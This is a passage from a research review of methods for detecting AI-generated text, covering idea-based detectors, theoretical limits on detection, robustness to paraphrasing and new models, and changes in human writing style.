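| Specifics a reader can use, or that only look specific | A shop earned 700 yuan in ten days, more than twice the highest expected cost of the prizes. | Software teams should use "risk reduction strategies" and Agile methods. |
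| Claims with limits, or claims that outrun the evidence | A new train fleet should enter service in mid-2022, starting from a Montreal depot. | A new car will "establish a permanent legacy" in its class. |
| Costs kept in view, or costs left out | A dog owner will stop at the first level of a qualification because the nearest training site is 250 miles away. | A laptop strikes an ideal balance of power, battery life and build. |

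The second contrast is the least obvious because machine text is often full of technical terms and numbers. A list of methods that never explains how to apply them could appear in advice to almost any software team, even though it looks concrete.

On 13,616 new items from 800 documents, 64 of the 79 features pointed in the expected direction, but each feature is weak by itself. For example, an item that cites a source the reader could look up had a 67 percent chance of getting a more human score than an item without one. People also write vaguely and leave out drawbacks, so a vague sentence or a missing drawback is poor evidence that AI wrote any one text.

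The contrasts are all about substance, but the method could hardly have found any other kind. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol only for features of single items, which excluded their order, and they had balanced the two groups so that each role appeared equally often in both. The contrasts also describe what IdeaLens scores high or low, which is close to, but not the same as, the difference between human and AI ideas.

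### Borrowed labels, short texts and shared ideas

Pangram's labels are the weakest part of the training data. If a person wrote up a chatbot's ideas in their own words, Pangram would probably label the page human, and IdeaLens would learn to treat those ideas as human. IdeaLens clearly did more than copy Pangram, since the two disagree sharply whenever ideas and words come from different sources, but Rajendhran and colleagues did not measure how much the wrong labels affected it. The best check on human writing uses web pages saved in April 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so it does not depend on Pangram's labels. IdeaLens flagged one of those 10,000 pages.

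Short texts contain fewer ideas to judge. The average detection rate was 87.5 percent for texts below 500 words and 90.4 percent for those above. The gap was much larger in one mixed collection of news, fiction, reviews and résumés, where IdeaLens caught 76.5 percent of the shorter AI texts and 97.5 percent of the longer ones.

The outline can also change from one run to the next. When the researchers extracted an outline five times for each of 200 randomly chosen documents, 94 percent of the documents got the same verdict every time. Among 200 documents close to the threshold, only 52.5 percent did. A borderline verdict may depend on which outline the model happened to write.

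IdeaLens can label a text only as human or AI, and neither label is correct for the many texts that have ideas from both. One benchmark includes peer reviews that a model wrote from a reviewer's notes. IdeaLens gave these an average AI probability of 68.5 percent, compared with 77.1 percent for reviews that a model wrote from the paper alone and 4.1 percent for human reviews that a model had polished. The order is sensible, but the 68.5 percent is the average probability of the AI label, not the share of ideas that came from a model.

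### Asking a frontier model about ideas

General-purpose models can also judge who came up with a text's ideas without an outline. Desai and colleagues asked for judgments about the ideas and the prose in a single prompt. On their full collection, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon were 89 to 90 percent accurate on ideas, compared with 87 percent for IdeaLens. The table gives results for a sample of 860 documents, on which Claude Fable 5.2 was also tested.

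| Judge | AI ideas in human prose | Human ideas in AI prose | Average of all four cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.0% | 99.3% | 96.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72.0% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 62.0% | 98.0% | 88.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.0% | 95.9% | 87.0% |
| IdeaLens | 68.0% | 93.4% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30.0% | 98.0% | 79.5% |

The first column is based on the 50 TwiceTold stories, which strongly affect the ranking. Gemini 4 Argon comes last because it recognized AI ideas in only 15 of them. On the other three cases it averaged 96.1 percent, ahead of IdeaLens at 92.4. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized 49 of the 50. It is unlikely to have learned the stories in its original training, because its knowledge cutoff is June 2026 and they came out in October. Its result shows that a detector does not need an outline to find a model's ideas in a person's prose, even though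 IdeaLens failed to do so when given the full stories.

This ability is recent. On the same sample, GPT-4o was 54 percent accurate on ideas in 2024, and GPT-5.2 was 80 percent accurate in 2025. Accuracy also depends on the prompt. GPT-6.1 Sol gained more than ten points on human ideas in AI prose when told to list its observations before giving a verdict.

Cheaper models may rely on shortcuts such as dates. When Desai and colleagues changed every year mentioned to 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash switched 29 of its 190 verdicts on ideas to "AI" and one to "human". Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each changed at most four. A date is part of a text's content, but an old date suggests only that the text predates chatbots, and anyone can add one.

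The models' explanations suggest that the signal lies in what a text says. They list openly stated themes and morals as signs of AI ideas, and precise factual or technical detail as a sign of human ones. This agrees with the contrasts from IdeaLens. But the models' input is the whole text, including its order and wording, so their accuracy can't show how much content, order and wording each contribute.

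### Comparing the claims in peer reviews

Peer review is a natural place to separate ideas from prose, because some conferences let reviewers use a model to polish their wording but not to generate their judgments. Unlike most texts, a review also has a known subject, so anyone who has the paper can have several models review it and read the results.

Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, built a detector on this comparison. A model first splits the review into separate claims. The detector then compares each claim that evaluates the paper, makes a suggestion or asks a question with the claims in three AI reviews of the same paper. It measures similarity of meaning on a scale where 1 means identical, and it keeps the best match:

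overlap = average, over the review's claims, of the highest similarity to any claim in the AI reviews.

If a review makes three claims with best-match scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its overlap is 0.7. The median overlap was about 0.73 for AI reviews and 0.64 for human ones. The human median stayed at about 0.64 after a model reworded the reviews. As an example of the overlap among AI reviews, one model's review of a machine-learning paper praised the rigor of the paper's theorems and asked whether the method would scale to very large networks, and other models made nearly the same points.

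The full detector also uses measures of wording, such as perplexity, to sort reviews into human, reworded human and AI. It correctly identified 91.2 percent of AI reviews. It mislabeled 0.7 percent of untouched human reviews as AI, and fewer than 3.5 percent of reworded ones.

In an ablation by Duarte and colleagues, measures of meaning alone gave a macro-F1 of 59 percent, measures of wording alone gave 76 percent, and both together gave 84 percent. The lower score for meaning does not by itself show that ideas are the weaker signal, because two of the three classes contain human ideas and differ only in their prose. With this mix of reviews, a classifier that used ideas to identify every AI review and guessed between the other two classes would score at most about 67 percent, which is not far above 59.

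Some of that 59 may come from length, because the measures of meaning include the number of claims. AI reviews averaged 32 claims, compared with 23 for both kinds of human review. The detection rate also fell to 67 percent when unfamiliar models wrote the reviews. The true share of fully AI-generated reviews at the ICLR 2026 conference is unknown, and estimates depend partly on how each detector defines that class. Pangram's EditLens labeled 24 percent of the reviews as fully AI-generated, while Sem-Detect labeled 5 percent and put far more in the reworded class.

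Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoNUTS*, tried to train a classifier to rely on content even when given the full text. They collected 315,535 peer reviews produced in six ways, including human reviews translated or polished by a model, AI reviews paraphrased by a second model, and human reviews with points added by a model. They labeled each review human, mixed or AI according to who supplied the content. They also trained the classifier to identify the source of the content and the source of the style separately. For a review that Qwen3 wrote and Gemini polished, for example, the correct answers were Qwen3 for content and Gemini for style.

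The detector's macro-F1 was above 98 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best general-purpose model that Chen and colleagues prompted, reached 59 percent. This is weaker evidence about ideas than the IdeaLens experiments, because the detector had access to all the wording, and the same models and procedures produced its training and test reviews. It could have learned the traces that each procedure leaves, such as how Gemini's polishing changes a human review, without learning anything about the quality of the criticism. Chen and colleagues also split the reviews at random within each class, which could put one version of a review in the training set and another in the test set. Duarte and colleagues avoided this by keeping all reviews of a paper in the same set.

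### How this fits with the discourse features

The studies of discourse features mostly agree with IdeaLens, even though they seemed to show that structure identifies machine text and IdeaLens hardly needs a text's arrangement. They agree because the features closest to pure arrangement were the weakest in the fiction studied by Russell and colleagues.

Madler's blog posts are harder to reconcile with this, because most of the typical AI traits there, such as a closing summary, concerned arrangement. A model trained only on roles could learn these traits, and they may explain part of its AUROC of 0.913. But a post arranged this way usually also contains generic claims, so the arrangement adds little to a detector that also uses the claims, even if it is common in AI text.

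Rajendhran and colleagues also ran IdeaLens on stories from the StoryScope collection, which allows a more direct comparison. It caught 97.0 percent of the AI stories, about the same as the classifier with 257 narrative features, but flagged only about 0.1 percent of the human stories, compared with the classifier's 11 percent. This is most likely because an outline records what happens in a story, while a fixed questionnaire reduces it to answers such as whether there is a subplot. Two stories can get the same answer even if their subplots are very different.

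Other differences could also explain the gap. IdeaLens was trained on far more documents, its threshold was stricter, and its outlines keep characters' names, which the questionnaire leaves out. To settle how much arrangement contributes, researchers would need texts that make the same claims in different orders and a description of arrangement detailed enough to mark a flashback or a repeated thesis, but none of these studies had both.

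## Is there a limit on what any detector can do?

The overlap between human and machine writing limits every detector, including ones not yet built. If a person and a model are equally likely to write a certain text, the text alone cannot show which of them wrote it. The overlap seems to be small in the collections researchers have tested, but it changes with the writers, models and prompts, and no one can measure it for all human and machine writing.

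### Measuring the overlap

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two probability distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose a story about the island ferry could end in only four ways, and a person and a model choose among them with these probabilities:

| Ending | Human | AI | Difference | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My aunt bought a rowing boat. | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
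| Nobody repaired the engine. | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The island adapted to change. | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| One woman found a new purpose. | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

TV is half the sum of the differences, or equivalently 1 minus the sum of the smaller probabilities. Both give 0.5 here.

The best possible detector picks the more likely source for each text, so it flags the last two endings. It catches 80 percent of the AI texts and wrongly flags 30 percent of the human ones. The gap between these rates is 0.5, which equals the TV, and flagging any other set of endings would give a smaller gap. If human and AI texts are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2, or 25 percent. As Schnell points out, perfect detection requires a TV of 1, which means no text a model might write could come from a person.

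### The ceiling on AUROC

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

At any threshold, the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate, inside a square with sides of 1. The highest possible curve starts at a detection rate of TV, rises by the same amount as the false positive rate, and levels off at 1. The area above it is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting the triangle's area from 1 gives the maximum AUROC, 1 − (1 − TV)²/2.

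| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |

Even the best detector may not reach this AUROC. For the four ferry endings, TV is 0.5 but the highest achievable AUROC is 0.79, because the best detector's ROC curve touches the limit at only one threshold.

The formula is a theorem, but it makes detection look hopeless only if TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues assume it does, and acknowledge that this is very hard to test because there are too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each. They instead sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of these groups in web text and in the output of four sizes of GPT-2. The estimated TV fell as the models grew, though GPT-2 is an old base model.

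The assumption also has some theoretical support. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) proved that training a large enough recurrent neural network to predict the next token makes its output nearly indistinguishable from its training text to any checker of limited size that examines a limited number of tokens at a time. Recurrent networks are an older design than the one behind today's chatbots.

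Neither result covers assistants, and the studies of grammar suggest that their later training moved them away from human style. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) calls detection a "transient phenomenon" that will end once models come close enough to human text. That could still happen, but it hasn't with the assistants tested so far. GPT-6.1 Sol's rates in the benchmark by Desai and colleagues (98.9 percent detection, 0.10 percent false positives) are possible only if the TV between the fully AI texts and the English human texts is at least about 0.99.

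### Does more text help?

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that detection can still work when the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing is small for a single text, because a detector may have many texts from the same source. Their example is a suspected bot account on social media, which may have hundreds of posts even if each one reveals little.

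Suppose a model always writes formal sentences, and people write them 90 percent of the time. The total variation distance (TV) between the two is 0.1 for a single sentence. If human sentences are independent of each other, the chance that 20 in a row are formal is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so the TV for 20 sentences is 0.88. For 44 sentences it is 0.99.

Evidence usually accumulates more slowly, because models also write some of the texts that are more typical of people. Chakraborty and colleagues' proof therefore uses a counting test that works for any two distributions. If the TV for one sample is δ, there is some set of texts that the model produces more often than people do, by a margin of δ. The detector counts how many of *n* samples fall in that set and places its threshold halfway between the counts it would expect from a person and from the model. This guarantees that

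TV for *n* samples ≥ 1 − 2e^(−nδ²/2).

For a δ of 0.1, the guarantee gives these figures:

| Independent samples | TV is at least | Best detector's error rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.836 | 8.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.987 | 0.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.9999 | 0.005% |

Halving δ quadruples the number of samples needed. The authors also give a formula for the number needed to reach a chosen AUROC. It assumes that the best detector always reaches the AUROC ceiling, but the ferry example shows that it may not.

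The guarantee depends on sentences being independent, and the sentences of an essay are not. Suppose people choose a voice once per essay instead of once per sentence, and 90 percent choose the formal one. The essays of that 90 percent are then the same as the model's throughout, so the TV stays at 0.1 however long the essays are. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to sentences that depend on one another within a topic, but they treat different topics as independent, so the extension doesn't help with a voice that lasts for a whole essay. Longer passages did help in their tests, where the AUROC of older detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 with length.

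Li et al. (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, found the exact share of tokens an editor must replace before extra length stops helping a detector, for a simplified kind of text. They assume that each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, that human writers differ from one another, and that an editor replaces some of the language model's tokens. Suppose one human writer uses every token, in every context, at least 80 percent as often as the language model does. An editor who replaces 20 percent of the language model's tokens in the right way can then reproduce that writer's style exactly, and no test can reliably tell the two apart at any length. If no writer comes closer to the language model than 80 percent and the editor replaces less than 20 percent of the tokens, a suitable test's errors shrink toward zero as the text grows.

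This boundary applies to the worst case, in which an editor knows both distributions perfectly. Without editing, detection in this theoretical model fails only if some person writes exactly as the language model does.

### When writers differ from one another

A teacher usually has one essay and doesn't know how that student normally writes. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, shows what this implies when some students write much as a model does. If a student's writing is within a TV of δ of the model's, a detector that catches a share β of AI essays must also flag at least β − δ of that student's own essays. Averaged over all students,

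false positive rate ≥ share of such students × (β − δ).

In Garland's example, 10 percent of students are within 0.05 of the model and the detector catches 80 percent of AI essays. It must therefore flag at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05), or 7.5 percent, of honest essays. A university could instead require that no student face a false positive rate above 1 percent. Under that rule, if the student closest to the model is at a distance of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6 percent of AI essays.

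These inputs are illustrative, because no one has measured how many students write this much like a model. The benchmark by Desai and colleagues suggests that few of its human writers did. If 10 percent of them had been within 0.05 of the AI texts, GPT-6.1 Sol could not have caught as many AI texts as it did without flagging at least 9.4 percent of the human ones. It flagged almost none. But those human texts were all in English, and a class of second-language writers with a narrow assignment could be closer to the model. Garland expects more overlap when everyone must summarize the same article in 500 words, and less when students write about their own experience.

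### Can structure reveal more than the full text?

A feature computed from a text cannot separate human and AI writing better than the text itself can. Anyone with the text can compute the feature, so any detector that uses the feature can also be run from the full text. This also holds when the feature is a language model's partly random answers to questions about the text, provided the model has no other information about the text's source. *Observer-Quotient Security* (2026) gives a short general proof.

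The ferry endings show how a feature can keep or lose information. One feature is whether the ending names a physical object, which groups the boat with the engine. People choose those endings 70 percent of the time and the model 20 percent, so this feature keeps the full TV of 0.5. Another feature is whether the ending is about a woman, which groups the aunt with the woman who found a new purpose. The probabilities are then 50 and 60 percent, so the TV drops to 0.1.

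The rule applies to the best possible detector, and real ones may miss information in the text. IdeaLens did much better on the TwiceTold stories when given outlines than when given the full text, even though Claude Fable 5.2 recognized nearly all of them from the full text. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues more generally that processing data can increase the information available to an observer with limited computing power, even though it adds none in the classical sense.

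Structural features can't raise the limit on what any detector can do, but they may make a detector more robust to rewording. Rewording can remove the vocabulary that a classifier relies on while leaving the plot or argument unchanged. If structural features still distinguish reworded AI text from human writing, some detector that reads the full text could too, but an existing classifier trained on unedited text may not be using those features.

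### Estimating TV from a detector's results

Since the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate can never exceed TV, any detector's test results give a lower bound on TV:

TV ≥ detection rate − false positive rate.

For example, Madler's structural classifier missed 9 of 1,450 AI blog posts, or 18 after rewording, and wrongly flagged 20 of 290 human ones.

| AI posts | Detection rate | False positive rate | Lower bound on TV |
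|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.994 | 0.069 | 0.925 |
| Reworded | 0.988 | 0.069 | 0.919 |

Rewording changed the bound by less than 0.01. With only 290 human posts, the estimate is uncertain. If the true false positive rate were 10 percent, the bound for the original posts would be about 0.89.

The bound applies to both the full text and the structural features. For the original posts, the full text gives a higher bound, because two classifiers that used it made no errors on the same test. Madler attributes part of one of the perfect scores to formatting, which counts toward TV like any other difference between the two sets of files.

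A weak detector doesn't prove that TV is small, because the AUROC formula gives only a lower bound on TV. IdeaLens's AUROC of 0.601 on role labels alone means that TV between the pages Pangram labeled human and those it labeled AI is at least 0.11. But a model trained on role labels reached 0.913, which means that TV is at least 0.58.

#### What the estimate leaves out

Madler's figure of 0.925 comes from comparing one mixture of human writing with one mixture of AI writing. Even if all nine missed posts came from one of the five models, the bound for that model would still be 0.90. But a sixth model could be much closer to human writing, as could one of the five with a different prompt, such as a request to imitate a particular blogger or to work from a writer's detailed notes.

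The estimate also doesn't apply to other human writers, such as students or novelists, and it can hide large differences between the companies. Most companies contributed no more than 20 posts, so in principle all 20 false positives could come from one company whose house style the classifier always labels as AI.

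## Do the differences survive rewriting, retraining and new models?

The differences between human and machine text usually survive rewriting and new model releases, but a detector trained on older text may miss them. Researchers can test this by changing one thing, such as the wording or the model, and measuring how far accuracy falls. The result depends heavily on whether they retrain the detector after the change. If a retrained detector succeeds, a usable difference must remain. Testing the old detector without retraining it shows how well a tool already in use would perform.

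### Naming the model after rewriting

Model attribution means identifying which model, or which company's model, wrote a text. It is a hard test of whether differences last, because models differ less from one another than from people, and rewriting can remove small differences more easily. Two studies seem to disagree about how well attribution survives.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of five chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained a classifier to identify which chatbot wrote each response. They then had another model paraphrase the responses, translate them into Chinese or summarize them, and trained a new classifier on each rewritten set. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) used texts about financial risk written by seven models, trained the main classifier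 only on the original texts, and tested it on identifying the source of rewritten ones.

| Version of the text | Sun and colleagues, trained on the same version | Armstrong, trained on originals only | Armstrong, rewrites added to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.8% | 98.7% | not reported |
| Translated | 91.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 53.1% | 99.8% |
| Summarized | 58.1% | not tested | not tested |
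| Rewritten in another style | not tested | 29.0% | 99.3% |

Guessing would score 20 percent with five models and about 14 percent with seven. Armstrong's translated texts went into another language and back.

Both results can hold because the classifiers were trained differently. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of paraphrases, so the classifiers could learn whatever traces remained in them. Armstrong's main classifier had learned word patterns that paraphrasing removed. The last column comes from a different classifier, which counts short character sequences, but the type of classifier doesn't explain the gap, because when this one was trained on originals alone, it too was right only 51 percent of the time on paraphrases and 49 percent on restyled texts. The rewritten texts still contained enough information to identify their source, but a classifier had to be trained on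 examples of rewriting to use it.

A detector's developers often don't know how someone has rewritten a text. To approximate this, Armstrong trained classifiers on three of four kinds of rewriting and tested them on the fourth, leaving out each kind in turn. Accuracy was 83.4 percent on restyled text and at least 99.7 percent on the other three kinds. Training on some kinds of rewriting therefore helps with related ones, but the experiment doesn't show how well the classifiers would handle a very different kind.

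Armstrong also let a classifier decline to answer when it was uncertain. It declined on most paraphrases and answered only 0.3 percent of them wrongly, but it answered 41 percent of restyled texts wrongly. Declining is a useful safeguard only if the classifier declines on unfamiliar text.

Sun and colleagues conclude that content as well as wording identifies a model, because their classifiers worked even on Chinese translations. For example, ChatGPT gave more background and detail than Claude, and a translation would keep that difference. But a translation or paraphrase also keeps the order of the points and much of the original's length. The classifiers were much less accurate on summaries, which remove more of these clues, but still did well above chance. Word choice clearly matters too, since a classifier identified the source of 88.9 percent of responses after the researchers shuffled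 the words.

#### Human or AI?

Telling human from AI text was much easier in Armstrong's study. The AUROC stayed above 0.9999 after every kind of rewriting. One likely reason is that a model did the rewriting, so the text was still machine-written even when it no longer resembled the first model's writing.

The choice of human texts probably also made the task easier. They were paragraphs from the risk sections of American companies' annual reports, filed in 2019 or earlier, while the AI texts were summaries. A classifier could score well by telling summaries from extracts, regardless of who wrote them. Armstrong limits the claim to this one comparison, and human-written summaries of the same material would make a fairer test. The evidence from stories and blog posts is better matched, and classifiers that used their discourse features lost less than two points of macro-F1 after rewording.

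### Training a model on someone else's writing

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples, can remove the signs a detector relies on. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) found that the detector Pangram caught 97 percent of literary excerpts by ordinary chatbots but only 3 percent of those by versions of ChatGPT fine-tuned on an author's complete works. No published study appears to have tested discourse features on such text. The excerpts were at most 450 words long, which leaves little room for subplots or time jumps, so a good test would need whole stories.

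Training can also pass one model's habits to another. Sun and colleagues trained two base models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy in distinguishing their text fell from 96.5 percent to 59.8 percent; guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. They also trained two copies of a Qwen model, one on Llama's responses and one on Gemma's, and a classifier told the copies' text apart 98.9 percent of the time.

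Inherited habits may explain why some companies' models are hard to identify. Desai and colleagues asked frontier models which company's model had written a text. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 98 percent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts from the other eight developers, neither it nor Gemini 4 Argon was right more than 35 percent of the time, and they usually mistook Kimi K3, by the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude. Shared habits could still help a detector recognize an unfamiliar model's text as AI-generated.

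### Marker words and em dashes

Well-known marker words can become outdated within two years. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) tracked 17 of them in papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. By 2024, 11 of the words were more than twice as common as in 2021 and 2022, but by 2026 seven of those 11 had fallen below their earlier rate. The rise and fall was especially clear for "delve". *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) reports that Geng and Trotta had also found this pattern.

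Newer models may use these words less, or authors may have learned to delete them. We can't tell which from published papers, because they contain only the final wording. In the CHI papers, broader changes lasted longer than the marker words. Word choice became denser and vocabulary wider, and neither trend had reversed by 2026.

Em dashes have not declined in the same way, at least in the published texts researchers have studied. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (Czuma, 2026) examined discussion sections in medical preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. The share with at least one em dash rose from 4.23 percent before ChatGPT's release to 11.58 percent afterward. A similar comparison between two periods before ChatGPT found almost no change. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports that the rate in congressional press releases was stable from 2021 through 2024 and roughly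 doubled in 2025. New staff after the 2024 election may account for part of that increase.

These studies measure what people publish, not what each new model writes. *The Last Fingerprint* measured 12 models directly and found rates ranging from zero em dashes per 1,000 words for Llama models to 9.1 for GPT-4.1. Some models kept using them even when told not to. The habit therefore depends heavily on the model, but these results don't show whether newer versions are dropping it. The decline in hard-to-read constructions from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is better evidence that a habit can fade between versions.

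Russell and colleagues argue that narrative features should last longer than such surface habits, because changing them means rewriting a story's structure. The small effect of rewording supports this. But their main test used stories by the same five models that supplied the training data, so it can't show whether later models' stories will have the same narrative features.

### Do detectors work on models released after them?

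Trained detectors usually work on text from later models, but they sometimes fail almost completely. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models each rewrite 4,000 abstracts published in the journal *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018. The models came from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba and were released between June 2023 and August 2026. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on the output of different models and set every threshold to flag 1 percent of human abstracts.

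| What the detector learned from | AI rewrites caught |
|---|---|
| The model being tested | 99.9% (median) |
| That model and the company's earlier ones | 99.3% (median) |
| Earlier models only, in 18 of 20 cases | 95.4% (median), 85.5% at worst |
| Earlier models only, tested on GPT-5 | 26.6% |
| Earlier models only, tested on Meta's Muse-Glimmer | 3.8% |

These failures did not increase steadily with time. A detector trained on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86 percent of the rewrites by the much later Qwen3.8, whereas one trained on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6 percent of the rewrites by any OpenAI model from GPT-5 onward. Detectors trained on newer models could also fail on older ones. Those trained on the three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2 percent of GPT-4's rewrites, so a journal that updates its detector might start missing older AI text.

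#### Vocabulary as a warning

Detectors tended to fail when a new model's vocabulary differed sharply from that of earlier ones. Nakajima and Mizuno measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the word frequencies of two models and *M* is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL(P‖M) is the sum of p × log₂(p/m) over all words. The result runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no words in common. Suppose two models choose only between "use" and "utilize". If one picks "use" 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent, the divergence is about 0.19.

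Across all 253 pairs of models, detection rates tended to be lower where vocabulary diverged more (rank correlation −0.85). The two models on which detectors failed, GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, also differed most from their companies' earlier models. Measuring a new model's vocabulary could therefore show early on that a detector needs retesting. But the correlation doesn't show that vocabulary caused the failures, since grammar may have changed in the same releases.

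#### The cost of keeping up

A journal could try to cover every model by running a separate detector for each and flagging any abstract that at least one detector flags. In the simulation by Nakajima and Mizuno, this caught at least 98.6 percent of each model's rewrites, but it also flagged 11.9 percent of human abstracts. Each detector wrongly flagged about 1 percent of human abstracts, but the detectors often flagged different ones, so the errors added up. A single detector trained on examples from all 23 models flagged only 0.8 percent of human abstracts, but it missed 33.8 percent of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even though some of that model's rewrites were in its training data.

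Commercial detectors have similar gaps. Pangram 3.3.2, a version the company retired in September 2026, flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts. It was also tested on rewrites, for which a model condensed a human abstract into key points and then wrote it out again. Pangram missed 6.5 percent of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8 percent of those by Muse-Glimmer. It missed 45.2 percent of rewrites in the health sciences and 26.5 percent in the social sciences. These miss rates may not apply to text that a model planned and wrote by itself.

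Retraining can close such a gap, but it takes time. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, tested the detector Pangram on abstracts by GPT-5.4 when OpenAI released that model in March 2026. Pangram flagged only 34 percent as AI-generated or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on older models. It improved substantially after an update in May. Pangram's developers had reported that it caught 99.5 percent of GPT-5.4's texts around the time of the release. It is unclear why the results differ, though the length of the texts and the prompts may have contributed.

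In the tests for *LLMTrace* (2025), a collection of human and AI text, newer models were no harder to detect than older ones, probably because the detectors' training data contained more text like that of the newer models. In the study of abstracts, Pangram's misses also had no clear relationship to the models' release dates. Detection therefore seems to depend less on a model's age than on how closely its text resembles the detector's training data.

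#### Learning from unlabeled text

Ren and colleagues propose a detector that learns from the texts it has to judge. It starts with known human texts and a mixed, unlabeled batch, then looks for texts in the batch that differ from the known human ones. This works because AI texts in the same batch tend to resemble one another. In their tests on new models, it did about as well as a detector trained on labeled text from those models, and sometimes better.

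The method suits a conference with thousands of submissions better than a teacher with one essay. It also assumes that the known human texts resemble current human writing. If people now write differently, the method could wrongly attribute that change to AI.

#### Frontier models as detectors

Frontier models used as detectors don't need labeled examples of a new model's text, which might help them keep up with new models. Desai and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as detectors and found that they did almost as well on stories newer than their training data as on older ones. But those same two models wrote some of the AI stories in the test, so the result doesn't show how well they would recognize text by a later generation of models.

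### Is human writing becoming more like AI text?

Detectors can also become outdated because people change how they write. Ren and colleagues tested this with research abstracts written before ChatGPT, so any that a detector flagged were errors. A detector trained on text from 2010 wrongly flagged 14.1 percent of human sentences from that year and 26.6 percent of those from 2020. A popular method for estimating the AI-generated share of a collection gave 2.3 percent for human abstracts from 2010 and 15.1 percent for those from 2020.

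The detectors in that experiment were small and judged single sentences, so their error rates are much higher than those of commercial tools. The increase still shows that ordinary changes in human writing can cause false accusations. Developers could add recent human text to the training data, but since 2022 it has been hard to know which texts people wrote without AI. Ren and colleagues suggest that developers may have to pay people to write under conditions that rule out AI use.

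It is also hard to tell whether false positives are rising, because we can't be sure whether recent text is human or AI. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged as AI 0.5 percent of news articles from November 2026 that Pangram had labeled human, and 0.01 percent of the known human texts in the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used. Human writing may have changed, or Pangram may have missed some AI articles.

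#### Less variety in style

Some evidence suggests that published writing has become more uniform. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied about 778,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and research abstracts. They scored the complexity of each text and measured how much the scores varied each month. After ChatGPT's release, this variation declined in all three collections, though among the abstracts it was already declining and then fell faster. In the stories and abstracts, but not the news articles, changes in the estimated share of AI text helped predict later changes in variation.

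The collections appear to include AI-written texts, so variety could have fallen even if people writing without AI had not changed how they write. The evidence for news is also mixed. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) cites a study of English news that found more AI-style vocabulary but no clear evidence that the writing had become more uniform.

An experiment by Sourati and colleagues gives stronger evidence that AI editing reduces variety. They had three models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts, all written before ChatGPT's release. Where the change was statistically significant, variation in complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent, although the texts kept nearly the same meaning. But when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, variation rose slightly, possibly by chance. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* also reports randomized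 trials in which people's texts became more alike when they wrote with a model.

#### Traces of a native language

Part of this trend is older than chatbots. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained two classifiers to infer an author's native language from an English research abstract. They tested the classifiers on 1,200 computational linguistics papers, divided among eight groups that included American and British English. Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

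| Years of publication | Qwen classifier | Gemma classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| 2016 to 2022 | 65.0% | 62.8% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 63.3% | 59.0% |

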